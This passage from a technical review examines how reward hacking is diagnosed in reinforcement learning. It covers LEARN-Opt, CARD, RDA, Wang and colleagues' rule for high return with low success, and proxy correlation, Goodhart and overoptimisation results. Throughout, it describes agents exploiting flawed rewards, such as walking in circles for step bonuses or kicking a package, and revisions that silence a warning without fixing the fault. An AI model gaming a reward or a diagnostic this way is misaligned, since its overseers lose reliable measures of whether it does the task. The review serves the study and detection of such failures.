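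The last column shows how much the choice of metric affects the search. Hand-written metrics helped considerably on the quadcopter and ant tasks, made little difference for the humanoid and the cabinet, and gave a worse average on Cartpole. On the ant task, they reduced the standard deviation between runs from 2.50 to 0.41. With the derived metrics, the search seems to have selected some poor rewards that it would have rejected with the hand-written ones.

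Cardenoso and Caarls also used the hand-written metrics to choose how many analysers LEARN-Opt should use and how many metrics each should have. On three of the five tasks they used to evaluate the system, they took 150 sets of candidates and checked how often LEARN-Opt picked the same winner as the hand-written metrics. Agreement rose with the number of analysers, up to three, but fell when each analyser used more metrics, so they settled on three analysers with one metric each. A second metric may measure something less central to the task, and the analyser then has to weigh the two.

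These objectives are also unusually easy to turn into metrics. For "Make the ant run forward as fast as possible", the hand-written metric is forward speed, which is almost stated in the objective. The results are much weaker evidence for tasks like the invented one, where the decisive fact is missing from the log.

### Checking a reward against known successes

CARD, a system presented by Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, doesn't derive a metric. It tests whether a new reward function ranks old rollouts correctly. A language model writes a reward, and CARD trains an agent on it and stores 100 rollouts. When the model revises the reward, CARD runs the new code over the stored rollouts before any further training. This check, trajectory preference evaluation, compares the average reward per step:

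g(τ) = (1/|τ|) Σₜ γᵗrₜ

where |τ| is the number of steps in trajectory τ. A reward is order-preserving if the lowest g among the successful rollouts is higher than the highest g among the failed ones. In practice, CARD calculates how often successes score above failures and accepts the reward if this accuracy exceeds 0.8. If the reward fails, the model receives the accuracy and details of two rollouts, and tries again without a new training run.

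Sun and colleagues divide total reward by episode length because episodes often end on success, which leaves a failed agent more time to collect reward. But the agent learns from the total, so dividing by length can hide a real fault in a reward that gives more for a long failure than for a short success. In the invented task, a failed episode with 80 forward moves and 6 pick-ups earns 2.8 over 100 steps, or 0.028 per step. A successful episode with 20 forward moves earns 1.9 over 30 steps, or 0.063 per step. The check would correctly rank the success higher and help the reward pass, even though the failure has the higher return. Strong discounting reduces this problem, and the discount factors in CARD's experiments ranged from 0.85 to 0.99.

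An agent that only picked up the key would earn about 0.1 per step, and the check would rank the failed rollout above the successful one. But CARD can compare only the rollouts it has stored, which come from agents trained on earlier rewards. If none of those agents used the exploit, the check cannot detect it.

CARD was tested on 12 robot manipulation tasks from two benchmarks, Meta-World and ManiSkill2. It did at least as well as expert-written rewards on ten of the tasks, and better on three. It used about 14,000 language-model tokens per task, compared with 663,000 for Eureka. Removing the ranking check from the feedback reduced performance on the three tasks where this was tested.

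CARD never queries a numerical official reward, but it relies on the environment's success flag. It uses the flag to sort rollouts into successes and failures, to calculate the success rate in the model's feedback, and to determine the final results. A diagnoser with this flag for the invented task would already know that C usually fails.

In one case, the model learned that successes should earn more than failures and added a reward of 10 for completing the task, after which the success rate rose significantly. A bonus this large can dominate the comparison between successes and failures, so passing that check afterwards is weak evidence that the other reward terms are sound.

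### Judging rollouts from video

Reward component statistics can be almost the same for a robot that pushes a box with its hands and one that leans on it. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) therefore give a vision-language model images of the rollouts in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*. In their system, the Reward Design Agent (RDA), the model first splits the instruction into about five to ten subtasks and writes several reward functions with a component for each subtask. RDA then trains a policy on each reward function and records three rollouts per policy.

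For every rollout, the model describes what the agent does in each subtask and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1, with an explanation. If a subtask fails, the model must mark all later ones as failed unless there is clear evidence of success. RDA keeps the policy with the highest average score. If any subtask needs revising, the model then revises the one that contributed most to the unintended behaviour. It also rewrites the reward to address the failures.

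In one example, a humanoid had to walk to a box, stand behind it and push it to a destination while maintaining contact. The humanoid leaned its torso against the box instead of using both hands. The model scored the hand-contact subtask 0.5 and rewrote the subtask to require continuous contact with both palms. It also changed the reward so that forward motion of the box counted only in proportion to the weaker hand's contact. This repair is much more specific than one based on the component averages alone would be.

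Lee and colleagues tested RDA on 12 tabletop tasks from ManiSkill and four humanoid tasks from HumanoidBench. They compared it with a version of Eureka that used the same language model and training budget but received only component statistics and a success rate as feedback. A second vision-language model, GPT-4.1, rated how well videos of the final policies followed the instruction, a measure they call the alignment rate. They measured success separately, with the benchmarks' own flags.

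| Benchmark | RDA: alignment | RDA: success | Eureka: alignment | Eureka: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ManiSkill | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| HumanoidBench | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.52 |

On the tabletop tasks, numerical feedback worked nearly as well as video. On the humanoid tasks, RDA followed the instructions better but succeeded less often.

To find out which parts of RDA helped, Lee and colleagues added them to Eureka one at a time on two tasks, plugging in a charger and pushing the package. Adding the analysis of rollouts raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82 and success from 0.55 to 0.83. The rise in success is the better evidence because it doesn't depend on a vision-language model's ratings. They also report that adding subtasks raised success to 1.00, but their results for the individual tasks don't support this. The full system's success was 0.67 on the charger and 1.00 on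 the package, an average of about 0.83.

RDA uses ground truth in its design as well as in its evaluation. The environment code that the model reads contains the success condition, and the model's instructions require a large reward when the success function returns true. The Eureka baseline had the same advantages, so the comparison is fair, but neither method had to infer the success condition.

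RDA's video judgements also depend on the training reward. The model receives the value of every reward component alongside the images, and is instructed to describe the behaviour from the images and then classify success using the reward values. If a component measures the environment incorrectly, the subtask score can repeat the error. Withholding the reward values until the model has scored the video would keep the proxy independent of them.

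### Comparing several proxies

When two proxies disagree about a rollout, at least one of them is wrong or they measure different things. Lee and colleagues' results for individual tasks contain several large disagreements:

| Task | RDA: alignment | RDA: success | Eureka: alignment | Eureka: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a package | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.95 |
| Lift a peg upright | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
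| Plug in a charger | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Basketball | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Eureka's humanoid nearly always got the package to its destination, but it did so by kicking or throwing it. Both proxies are probably right here, because the flag tests only where the package ends up, while the instruction also describes how to move it. Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on which proxy is closer to the official objective.

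RDA's policies for the charger received perfect alignment ratings although their success rate was 0.67. The success function requires the charger to be within 5 millimetres of its target position and 0.2 radians of its target angle. A charger that is slightly out of place can easily look correct on video, so the diagnoser should rely on the state log rather than the video for this task.

The basketball result is harder to explain because a top rating means that the agent performed all actions and achieved all goals as intended, but the flag recorded no successes. The researchers observed that the reward for catching the ball discouraged the agent from exploring throws at the basket, which suggests that the video ratings were wrong. This task also accounts for much of RDA's advantage in alignment. The average over the humanoid tasks is 0.70 for RDA and 0.47 for Eureka with basketball included,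 and 0.60 and 0.46 without it.

Agreement among proxies is good evidence only if they make their mistakes independently. Suppose three proxies each choose the better of two policies 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right in 51.2% of cases and all wrong in 0.8%, so a unanimous choice is wrong only about 1.5% of the time. Now suppose the task description misleads all three in 10% of cases and their errors are otherwise independent. Each proxy can still be right 80% of the time overall, but a unanimous choice is now wrong about 14% of the time, and the diagnoser can't tell from the vote alone which situation applies.

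Proxies that come from one description are especially likely to share errors like this. LEARN-Opt's three analysers use the same language model and the same text, so a majority vote can remove an occasional bad metric but can't supply a requirement that the text omits. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to rate the videos to limit any bias towards GPT-5, which designed the rewards. But both models received the same instructions, which the researchers had written themselves for the humanoid tasks. If those instructions omitted part of the official objective, both models would probably have missed it.

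In the invented task, a milestone count, a check that the agent stops in the far room, and a measure of its distance from that room would all rate C about as highly as B. Adding a fourth proxy without information about the square would not help distinguish B from C. A video that showed the square might help, but only if the instruction told the model to check whether the agent stopped there.

The diagnoser can discover this gap, without knowing where the square is, by scripting episodes that each fetch the key, open the door and stop in a different cell of the far room. The square stays in the same place throughout, so at most one episode can succeed. A proxy that passes them all is wrong about nearly every one, so a pass for policy C is very weak evidence that the policy completes the task.

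## High return with low success: a diagnostic rule and its tests

If the training return is high but a task proxy indicates that the agent seldom completes the task, the agent is probably collecting reward in some other way. Wang and colleagues turned this idea into an automatic rule and used it to help a language model repair reward functions it had written. Agents trained on the repaired rewards succeeded far more often. However, the controls suggest that much of the improvement came from general advice in the model's instructions, and it is uncertain how much the rule added.

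### Write, probe, diagnose, revise

The procedure treats reward design as debugging, and repeats four steps:

1. A language model reads a description of the environment and writes a reward function in Python. The function starts from the environment's own reward and adds shaping, using information such as the agent's position, what it is carrying and a short text about the latest event.
2. An agent trains on this reward in a probe run of 500 episodes.
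3. A program calculates the agent's success rate and its mean shaped reward per episode, and checks them against fixed rules.
4. The language model receives its own code, the two numbers, any diagnosis and a standing list of common faults. It then writes a new version.

The loop ends after three rounds, or sooner if the success rate in the probe run reaches 95%. The researchers then discard the probe agent and train a new one on the final reward for 3,000 episodes. They use only proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common training algorithm, and acknowledge that other algorithms might fail in different ways.

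The program in step 3 can make three diagnoses:

| Diagnosis | Mean shaped reward | Success rate | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible reward hacking | Above 0.5 | Below 0.2 | None |
| Weak shaping | Below 0.1 | Below 0.1 | None |
| Learning plateau | Any | Between 0.1 and 0.7 | More than 1,000 probe episodes, with success changing by less than 0.05 |

The plateau rule can never apply to a probe run of 500 episodes, which is useful for judging the other results.

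The success rate comes from the environment, so the results are evidence about an easier problem than diagnosis from trajectories and reward components alone.

The rule depends heavily on the success rate. In the Farama Foundation's DoorKey environment, the reward for a success is always below 1, so a success rate below 0.2 means that this reward contributes less than 0.2 to the mean return. If the language model adds its bonuses to that reward as instructed, a mean return above 0.5 must include more than 0.3 from shaping, so the rule flags an agent only if shaping supplies more than 60% of its return. Without the success rate, a mean return of 0.5 could come entirely from reaching the goal.

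### The rule applied to the invented policies

In the invented task, the diagnoser has no success flag but can use entry into the far room as a substitute. The table applies the rules to the three policies and to two variations from earlier. One is the early checkpoint that could still develop into either A or B. The other is policy A's behaviour under the repaired reward, which gives a potential-based bonus for the key and nothing for forward moves.

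| Policy | Mean return | Far room entered | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.910 | 5% | Possible reward hacking |
| B | 1.838 | 95% | None |
| C | 1.977 | 98% | None |
| Early checkpoint | 1.510 | 5% | Possible reward hacking |
| A under the repaired reward | 0.110 | 5% | None |

Of the three policies, only A meets the condition for reward hacking. C does not, because it nearly always enters the far room, although it usually stops in the wrong place.

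All three policies have a mean return above 0.5, so room entry alone separates A from the others. Wang and colleagues chose the threshold for tasks in which reaching the goal is worth about 1 and the bonuses are small. The invented task has larger bonuses, so a suitable threshold for it would be higher. Multiplying every reward by 0.1 would leave the ranking of the policies unchanged but reduce A's mean return to 0.291, which is too low for the rule to flag A.

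The early checkpoint gets the same diagnosis as A even if it later becomes B, because the rule uses only the averages from one probe run.

Under the repaired reward, the rule gives no diagnosis for A's behaviour because A's mean of 0.11 falls between the two limits. The same is true of any agent with a low success rate and a mean between 0.1 and 0.5. The absence of warnings is therefore weak evidence that the reward is working.

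### The faults in the generated rewards

Wang and colleagues found two common types of fault in the generated rewards. In the first, which they call reward flooding, a continuous stream of small rewards outweighs the reward for completing the task. Their clearest case is the DoorKey agent that learned to walk in circles. The rule easily flags this agent because its success rate was only about 5% and, at 0.02 per forward step, 26 steps in an episode take its shaped reward above 0.5.

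The second type is a misunderstanding of the environment or its programming interface. For example, actions in these grid tasks are numbered, with 0 for turning left and 2 for moving forward, but the language model sometimes treated the numbers as compass directions. In other cases, it used information fields that don't exist.

To check these categories, the researchers labelled 49 reward functions by hand and compared the labels with those from a separate language model. They labelled 23 functions as flooding, 17 as misunderstanding and only one as weak shaping, and put the rest in a mixed or fault-free group. When the model assigned one of the two common types, its label matched the researchers' in 32 of 34 cases. It identified all the misunderstanding cases but only 65% of the flooding cases. Across all categories, the labels matched for 35 of the 49 functions.

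This is reasonable evidence that a language model can recognise the common faults, but the audit did not test the numerical rules. The researchers also supplied the reference labels, so the agreement may partly reflect how they defined the categories.

Misunderstandings of the environment were the main fault in the grid tasks, where Wang and colleagues consider their method most useful, but none of the three rules tests for them. These misunderstandings can look like weak shaping or hacking, so the program might report one of those instead and miss the coding error.

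### One reward function over three probe runs

In the researchers' DoorKey example, the first reward function gave 0.2 for picking up the key and 0.25 for opening the door, once each. It also gave 0.01 for every step the agent held the key before opening the door, although the instructions had asked for one-time bonuses. An agent that held the key for more than 25 steps could earn more from holding it than from the door bonus.

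The probe run had a success rate of 29%. In the next version, the model removed the bonus for holding the key and added one for moving further across the grid than before, and the rate rose to 67%. Another revision brought it to 78%. Final training on the last version reached 99%.

The rules could not have diagnosed the original fault, because a 29% success rate is too high for both the hacking rule and the weak-shaping rule. No rule could have applied in the later rounds either, because the probe was too short for the plateau rule. The model still removed the faulty bonus, possibly because the standing list of common faults included a warning against per-step rewards.

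Wang and colleagues also credit the improvement partly to code that tracks the agent's progress through each room. But in the final reward function they print, that code only stores the furthest position reached and never changes the reward. The changes that could affect training were removing the holding bonus and a penalty late in the episode, slightly increasing the door bonus, and adding a penalty for standing still for more than 60 steps. The researchers did not test these changes separately, so the example doesn't show which of them helped.

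### Results on the main tasks

The refined rewards worked much better than the model's first attempts on two tasks. On the 8-by-8 version of DoorKey, the average success rate over ten random seeds was 2.3% without shaping, 58.3% with the first-attempt rewards and 97.6% after refinement. Success with the first-attempt rewards had a standard deviation of 47.3 percentage points, so many runs must have either almost always succeeded or almost always failed.

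The quality of the reward code explains most of this variation. Wang and colleagues trained agents on five generated rewards, using the same five training seeds for each, and estimated that differences between the rewards accounted for 96% of the variance across the 25 results (interval 66% to 100%). For DoorKey, repairing a bad reward should therefore help much more than retraining with another seed.

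In the other task, KeyCorridor, the agent must explore to find a key in another room, then pick up an object behind a locked door (Farama Foundation, *Key Corridor*). Refinement raised the average success rate from 31.2% to 86.7%. The average was 11.7% without shaping and 29.2% with handwritten shaping. The median seed reached 100%, but one reached only 19% and another 50%.

Both improvements over one attempt remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons in the main analysis. The method did not help in FourRooms, where agents without shaping succeeded 27.2% of the time, more often than agents with any of the shaped rewards. In two harder grid tasks, almost no agents succeeded with any reward.

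### How much the diagnosis contributed

A second or third attempt at writing the reward might help even without a diagnosis. The refined rewards also required more training in total (4,500 episodes across three probe runs and the final run), which might help too. Wang and colleagues tested both explanations and varied the information the language model received between attempts.

| Method | DoorKey-8×8 success | KeyCorridor success |
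|---|---|---|
| One attempt, 3,000 episodes | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| One attempt, 4,500 episodes | 57.9% | 54.8% |
| Best of three independent attempts | 92.3% | 60.1% |
| Refinement with the two numbers only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Refinement with the numbers and a fixed list of faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Refinement with the numbers, the list and the diagnosis | 97.6% | 86.7% |

Extra training did not help on DoorKey. On KeyCorridor, it raised the single-attempt average by 23.6 percentage points, about two-fifths of the full method's gain.

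Choosing the best of three independent rewards after short probe runs also worked well, without any diagnosis. The full method had higher averages on both tasks, but with ten seeds the differences could be due to chance. On a third task, UnlockPickup, both methods reached 24.3%.

The researchers then repeated the refinement with only the success rate and the mean reward, and told the model to improve the reward because the results were suboptimal. The hacking rule uses the same two numbers, so the model could have identified a high reward with low success on its own. It still did much worse than with the full prompt. On KeyCorridor, the success rate was 11.5%, no better than without shaping.

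Adding a fixed list of faults, which did not depend on what the probe had shown, recovered much of the difference. On KeyCorridor, adding the list raised success by 59.2 percentage points over the numbers alone (95% confidence interval 32.1 to 83.5). The list included a warning against per-step bonuses, an explanation of the action numbers, and a suggestion to reward progress in position if the shaping was too weak. It therefore gave the model practical advice for writing rewards in these environments as well as a vocabulary for describing faults.

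The automatic diagnosis added another 16.0 points on KeyCorridor and 10.0 on DoorKey, but both confidence intervals include zero. One of the ten DoorKey seeds accounts for 9.9 of the 10.0 points, because it succeeded 1% of the time with the fixed list and 100% with the diagnosis. The other nine averaged about 97% under both conditions. Wang and colleagues call this suggestive evidence that a diagnosis can rescue hard cases, but the difference could also come from randomness in the model's rewrites.

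Further comparisons used matched prompts on three language models, Haiku 4.5, Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The effects varied with the task and the model, and none of the six contrasts remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Without that correction, six independent tests at the usual 5% level have a 26% chance of producing at least one false positive. The results give no good reason to expect that adding the diagnosis will help with a new model or task, although a small study can miss a real effect.

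### False alarms on KeyCorridor

Wang and colleagues also removed the rules one at a time and reran the whole procedure. Each average in the table covers only three seeds.

| Rule removed | DoorKey-8×8 success | KeyCorridor success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 71% |
| Possible reward hacking | 95% | 100% |
| Weak shaping | 64% | 100% |
| Learning plateau | 97% | 18% |

Without the hacking rule, success on KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100%. The researchers suggest that the rule produced false alarms, which led the language model to revise rewards that were already working.

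Suppose a reward gives 0.3 for picking up the key and 0.3 for opening the door, once each, in line with the researchers' instructions. An agent that does both in 90% of the probe episodes earns 0.54 on average without ever reaching the object. Because its success rate is near zero, the rule would flag it for reward hacking, although it has learned most of the task and collected each bonus only once.

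A repetition count would help here because it would show no excess pick-ups. Wang and colleagues recommend switching the rule off or raising its threshold when the record of the probe shows useful progress. Following this advice requires examining the trajectories anyway, so the rule is better used to flag them for inspection than to diagnose reward hacking by itself.

The 29-point rise in the rerun after removing the hacking rule is weak evidence of false alarms, because chance alone can change the results by more than that. The last row of the table shows the average on KeyCorridor falling from 71% to 18% after the plateau rule was removed. That rule could not apply in these probes, so removing it did not change the procedure.

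Repeated tests of the default method on KeyCorridor confirm the problem. Success was 86.7% in the main experiment, which used ten seeds, but 55.2% and 53.2% in two later experiments with up to five seeds, and 40% in another with three. The language model generated new reward functions for each experiment.

One of the five-seed experiments removed the event descriptions to test whether they helped, and success on KeyCorridor rose from 55.2% to 86.8%. Wang and colleagues inspected the generated code and concluded that some descriptions concerned partial progress with irrelevant objects, which led the model to reward the wrong events. Their explanation is plausible, but the increase is no larger than the differences between reruns of the default method.

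### Locomotion without a success condition

The false alarms in the walking and running tasks are much better established. Wang and colleagues used Hopper and Half-Cheetah, whose standard rewards increase as the robots move forward. Neither task defines success, and the software recorded every episode as a failure. The success rate was therefore zero, while the mean reward for Half-Cheetah was around 2,000. Every probe met the condition for reward hacking, however well the robot ran.

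The language model received the same warning each round and, according to the researchers, systematically removed useful shaping terms. It is less clear whether this lowered the final return. Half-Cheetah averaged 2,040 after these revisions and 2,190 with one attempt, but the standard deviations were 685 and 405. Hopper averaged slightly more with the faulty warnings (525) than with one attempt (485).

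This fault would be easy to miss in a log that stores only success rates, because a rate of zero can mean either that the agent always failed or that nobody defined success. Before using a success flag, the diagnoser should check that it can be true, for example by running a scripted solution. If the environment has no success condition, the log should leave the success rate blank.

Wang and colleagues replaced the rule for these tasks with two checks on the trend in the return. Let r̄₁ be the mean return in the first half of the probe run and r̄₂ the mean in the second half. The program reports a decline if

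r̄₂ < 0.9 × r̄₁

and stagnation if

|r̄₂ − r̄₁| < 0.05 × r̄₁

A new prompt also gave the model instructions for locomotion, such as adding bonuses for reaching certain speeds and keeping the shaping below 10% of a typical return. This prompt omitted the success rate.

This necessarily removed the false warnings, because the rule that produced them was no longer active. It didn't clearly improve the robots' performance. Half-Cheetah averaged 2,215 over six seeds, almost the same as with one attempt. Hopper averaged 472, compared with 453 without shaping. Training Hopper without shaping for 1,600 episodes instead of 1,000, to match the total that refinement used, raised its average to 882. On this task, using the probe-run episodes for ordinary training would have worked better.

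The trend checks that replaced the rule can detect unstable or stalled training, but they are likely to miss reward hacking because an agent that hacks its reward usually has a rising return. If the early agent in the invented task develops into policy A, its return rises from 1.51 to 2.91 and passes both checks.

The formulas assume that the return is positive. If it rose from −100 to −95, the program would report a decline, because −95 is below 0.9 × −100, which is −90. Comparing the change with the absolute value of the first return would fix this error, but percentage changes would still be unreliable for a return near zero.

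### Sensitivity to thresholds and probe length

Wang and colleagues varied the thresholds to test whether the method depends on their exact values. The low, default and high thresholds were 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0 for the mean reward in the hacking rule, and 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1 for the change in success in the plateau rule. The table shows success rates for up to five seeds per setting.

| Rule and task | Low threshold | Default | High threshold |
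|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking rule, DoorKey-8×8 | 80.0% | 94.2% | 98.6% |
| Hacking rule, KeyCorridor | 74.0% | 53.2% | 48.2% |
| Plateau rule, DoorKey-8×8 | 80.4% | 94.2% | 66.3% |
| Plateau rule, KeyCorridor | 100.0% | 53.2% | 68.8% |

On KeyCorridor, the agents' average fell with a higher threshold for the hacking rule and rose with a lower one. If false alarms were holding the agents back, the opposite should have happened, because fewer rewards exceed a higher threshold and trigger an alarm. But neither change is distinguishable from chance. The confidence interval for the lower threshold, for example, runs from a loss of 26.0 percentage points to a gain of 64.4.

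Only one threshold change, the low setting of the plateau rule on KeyCorridor, had a confidence interval that excluded zero. It showed an apparent gain of 46.8 points, but the rule was inactive, so the researchers rightly treat the gain as variation between reruns. The same caution should apply to the rest of the table, which doesn't support choosing one threshold over another.

The length of the probe run may matter more. Across three tasks with three seeds each, average success after final training was 62% with 300-episode probes, 78% with 500 and 96% with 800. Much of the increase came from KeyCorridor, where the averages were 49%, 40% and 100%. On DoorKey, 500-episode probes did as well as 800-episode ones, but one of the three seeds with a 300-episode probe ended with no successes.

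Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to less noisy measurements. Random variation in the success count is unlikely to be the main reason, because the standard error of a 20% success rate is already about 1.8 percentage points with 500 independent episodes, and falls only to 1.4 with 800. It may matter more that the agent learns during the probe, so a longer run gives it time to get past the stage where it collects bonuses without succeeding.

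Suppose an agent fails in its first 400 episodes and then succeeds 90% of the time. Its average success rate is 18% after 500 episodes, which is low enough for the hacking rule to flag it, and 45% after 800. The rate over only the last 100 episodes is 90% in both cases. A diagnoser who uses this rule should therefore compare early and late episodes within the probe before asking a language model to rewrite the reward.

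## When the proxy and the official objective part

Policy C would pass every check described so far, even though it completes the task in only 10% of episodes. The checks use only the log, which doesn't record the one requirement that C usually fails. A trusted proxy can also be misleading because it tracked the goal only in the behaviour of earlier agents, or because someone used it to choose among many candidates, which favours those whose proxy scores are too high.

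### Policy C's clean log

Policy C's contribution ratios are close to policy B's, its log shows no excess repetition, and it enters the far room in 98% of episodes, compared with 95% for B. But its official score is 10%, and B's is 93%.

C's return is only 0.139 higher than B's, and 0.1 of that comes from five extra forward moves, so C hasn't found a large source of reward to exploit. Training never favours the marked square over any other cell.

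Better analysis of the same log would not help. In 88% of episodes, C enters the far room but doesn't stop on the square. Suppose it stops in the same cell just inside the door in all of these episodes, and the designer moves the square there. C's official score would rise to 88%. B's would fall to at most 2%, because B enters the far room without stopping on the original square in only 2% of episodes.

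The log would be the same in both cases, provided the agents don't react to the mark itself. Any method that uses only the log would then give the same verdict in both cases and be wrong in one of them.

### Missing requirements

In their survey of large models, Wang and colleagues describe evaluators as lossy, meaning that they give many different behaviours the same score. A flawed checker can give equal marks to a valid proof and a fabricated argument, just as a count of milestones gives almost equal marks to B and C.

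*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar omission in CCC, a C compiler developed under human guidance with an extensive test suite. CCC passed 97.8% of 46 tests of individual language features but only 83.3% of 299 held-out tests. It handled most valid programs correctly, and its main fault was accepting invalid ones, such as a program that declares the same variable twice. The test suite used in development checked only that valid programs gave correct output, so adding more tests of that kind would not have exposed the fault.

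### Correlations that optimisation breaks

A developer with official scores for some earlier agents might use them to validate a proxy. Across equal numbers of episodes from A and B, the correlation between entering the far room and official success is 0.97. In C's episodes, the correlation is 0.05, because C nearly always enters the room and its success depends on what it does next.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models this situation by writing the reward as

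r = αq + (1 − α)s

where q is the true acceptability of an output, s is a feature that people happened to reward in the preference data, and α is between 0 and 1. If s and q rise together in the data, r predicts acceptability well. Optimisation can then raise r by increasing s alone. The paper includes a small example in which the reward looks predictive during training but optimising it lowers the true acceptance rate.

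Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested how such failures depend on the agent's capability. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for simulated traffic control, pandemic response, blood glucose control and an Atari game. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights, while others measured a different quantity or covered only part of the area that mattered. They then varied the size of the agent's network and, in some tasks, the length of its training, the precision of its actions or the quality of its observations.

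In one traffic task, the true reward depended on commute times, but the proxy measured average speed. Agents with small networks learned to merge their cars onto a busy highway, while agents with larger networks learned to stop on the ramp. Stopping kept the average speed high because most of the cars were on the highway, but it left the passengers on the ramp stuck.

In four of the five settings where hacking occurred, the true reward fell when increasing the network's size suddenly changed the agent's behaviour, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. A larger agent could therefore exploit a reward that seemed safe in a test run with a small one.

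Pan and colleagues also measured the correlation between proxy and true returns over 30 rollouts per policy. It was positive in most cases, even for agents that were hacking their reward. A positive correlation is therefore weak evidence that a proxy is safe to optimise.

Because phase transitions give little warning, the researchers proposed an anomaly-detection task called Polynomaly. A detector receives a trusted policy with acceptable performance and must decide whether another policy is also acceptable. Their baseline detectors compare the actions the two policies would take in the states the unknown policy visits, but none was reliable on every version of the task. With B as the trusted policy, this method might well catch C, because C stops just inside the door where B would keep walking. But someone first has to establish that B is trustworthy, which requires information about the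 official objective.

### How far a correlated proxy can be trusted

Laidlaw and colleagues derive a guarantee for this situation in *Correlated Proxies*. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and true rewards over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. Let ΔP be a new policy's gain in proxy return over the reference policy, and ΔT its gain in true return. Both returns are normalised for the discount factor, and each gain is divided by the standard deviation of the corresponding reward under the reference policy. Then

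ΔT ≥ (1/r) × [ΔP − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

where χ² measures how far the new policy's distribution of states and actions has moved from the reference policy's.

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1. If χ² is 1.44, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6 × 1.2)/0.8 = 0.35. If χ² is 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the same proxy gain no longer guarantees any improvement.

The bound requires r to be positive and the new policy to visit only state-action pairs that the reference policy also visits. It also requires a value for r. Calculating r takes true rewards for at least a sample of the reference policy's behaviour, so a diagnoser with no official scores would have to assume a value.

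Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in five environments by penalising agents for moving away from the reference policy. With a penalty based on χ², the agents earned more true reward than the reference policy in every environment. In the glucose task, the reference policy scored −72,600, the penalised agent −47,600 and an agent with no penalty −599,000. However, these results are for the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, and a diagnoser couldn't identify that strength without the official score.

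### Choosing the best of many candidates

Even a proxy that is right on average overrates the candidates it selects. Suppose a designer trains policies on 16 candidate rewards, as Eureka does in each round, and keeps the policy with the highest proxy score. Let each policy's proxy score be X + Z, where its true quality X and the proxy error Z are independent standard normal variables.

The highest of 16 independent standard normal values averages about 1.77. The proxy score has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, so the winner's average proxy score is 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected true quality for a proxy score p. When both variables are normal with mean zero, it is

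E[X | X + Z = p] = p × Var(X) / [Var(X) + Var(Z)]

Here the two variances are equal, so the winner's average proxy score of 2.50 is half true quality (1.25) and half error. With 100 candidates, the winner would average 3.55 on the proxy and 1.77 in true quality. Searching more candidates still improves true quality, but the proxy overstates it by more.

This is a mild form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues call it regressional Goodhart and point out that it can't explain a fall in true quality. They attribute that fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation reaches unusual outputs where the proxy relates differently to the goal.

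A small change to the example shows how such a fall can happen. Suppose one candidate in 20 exploits a flaw in the proxy and has a proxy score of 6 but a true quality of −2. The other candidates are unchanged.

| Number of candidates | Winner's average proxy score | Winner's average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 2.30 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 3.36 | −0.01 |
| 16 | 4.46 | −0.57 |

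Choosing among two or four candidates gives a better result than picking one at random. With 16 candidates, there is a 56% chance that at least one exploits the flaw, and if one does, it is almost always chosen. The proxy score keeps rising as candidates are added, so it can't be used to tell when the search has become harmful.

Gao and colleagues measured this pattern in language models. They used a large reward model as the "gold" standard, trained smaller proxy reward models on its judgements, and optimised outputs against the proxies. They expressed the amount of optimisation as d, the square root of the KL divergence between the original and optimised policies, which measures how much the probabilities of their outputs differ. For best-of-n sampling, which generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score followed

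R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly further optimisation erodes it. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. The researchers chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 outputs, then tested it successfully with up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had lower values of β, so optimisation eroded the gain more slowly.

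*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. The experiments used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

A diagnoser can estimate d by comparing the two policies, but needs gold scores to estimate α and β. Gao and colleagues also found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, so their results don't show how to find the gold score's peak from the proxy curve alone. Their gold scores came from another model, and they acknowledge that the experiments leave out any difference between those scores and what people want.

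More preference data raises the limit only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the choice of a response as a selection among independent normal variables, and find that the achievable true gain is roughly proportional to

√min{K, log(pM)}

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the data, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If data is the limiting factor and pM is 1,000, doubling the gain would require a pM of about one trillion. In their experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard, this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation. It implies that a designer should allow K to grow only about as fast as log(pM).

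### Diagnostics that become targets

A diagnostic becomes part of the objective when a designer keeps revising the reward until the diagnostic no longer detects a fault. If a language model revises the reward after receiving the diagnosis as a warning, as in the DoorKey experiments by Wang and colleagues, its changes can remove the warning without fixing the fault.

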